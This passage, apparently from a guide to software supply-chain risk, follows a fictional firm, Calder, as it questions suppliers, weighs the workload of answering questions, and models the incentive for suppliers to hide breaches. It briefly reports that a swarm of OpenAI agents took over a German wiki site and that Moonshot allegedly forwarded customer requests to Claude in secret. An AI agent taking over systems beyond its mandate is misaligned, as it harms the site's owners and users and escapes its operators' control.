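If each of Calder's 40 suppliers depends on 25 others, Calder's software could indirectly depend on as many as 1,000 companies. Calder has no contract with most of them and can't send them questions, so it has to ask its direct suppliers about the companies they use.

Those answers may arrive slowly. Suppose PageLift's developer must warn a hosting company, which must warn the agent's supplier, which must warn Calder, and each has 24 hours to do so. Calder could wait three days for the warning even if everyone kept to the contract, so its analyst reads public notices about important components directly.

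A problem at a distant supplier also may not affect the vendor's customers. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which cites CNBC. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so a company can download it and run it on its own servers without sending Moonshot anything. A Cursor customer who reads Anthropic's claim that Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude should therefore ask whether Cursor ran the model itself or sent requests to Moonshot's service.

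### The burden of asking

Answering customers' questions takes up the supplier's time when its security staff are busiest. If 400 customers each send 30 questions and every answer takes five minutes, the supplier needs 1,000 hours to reply. If they each send three, it needs 100 hours. If the supplier publishes one clear statement and every customer accepts it, the work might take an afternoon.

Calder therefore looks for a public statement first, and writes to the supplier only if the statement leaves out something it needs, such as whether the malware could read Calder's own key. It also searches its bills of materials before writing. On the January morning, that search reduced the emails from 40 to four. The three suppliers that had never provided a bill of materials could have avoided the question by sending one.

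### When disclosure costs a supplier its customers

A supplier that expects to lose customers whenever it reports a breach has a reason to keep quiet. In a hypothetical case, a supplier would lose $100,000 in contracts if it reported a breach and $400,000 if it was caught hiding it. Hiding the breach would be cheaper on average if the chance of discovery was below 25% ($100,000 ÷ $400,000).

Buyers can change both amounts. If prompt reporting cost the supplier only $20,000, hiding a breach would pay only if the chance of discovery was below 5%. If the contract also raised the cost of being caught to $800,000, the threshold would fall to 2.5%. Managers may not make this calculation, and some would report a breach whatever the cost, but the incentive still exists.

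Even a closely watched developer may stay silent about an incident. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier that year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI later denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them.

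Calder's chief tells suppliers in advance that an early warning will never by itself be a reason to end the contract, but a late one may be. The chief will still restrict or suspend a product if the danger requires it, even if the supplier has been honest, and will say what evidence would lift the restriction. After the January incident, the chief notes in the supplier's file, for the next yearly review, that the supplier's build system installed a new release without checking it and that the supplier admitted this in less than three hours.
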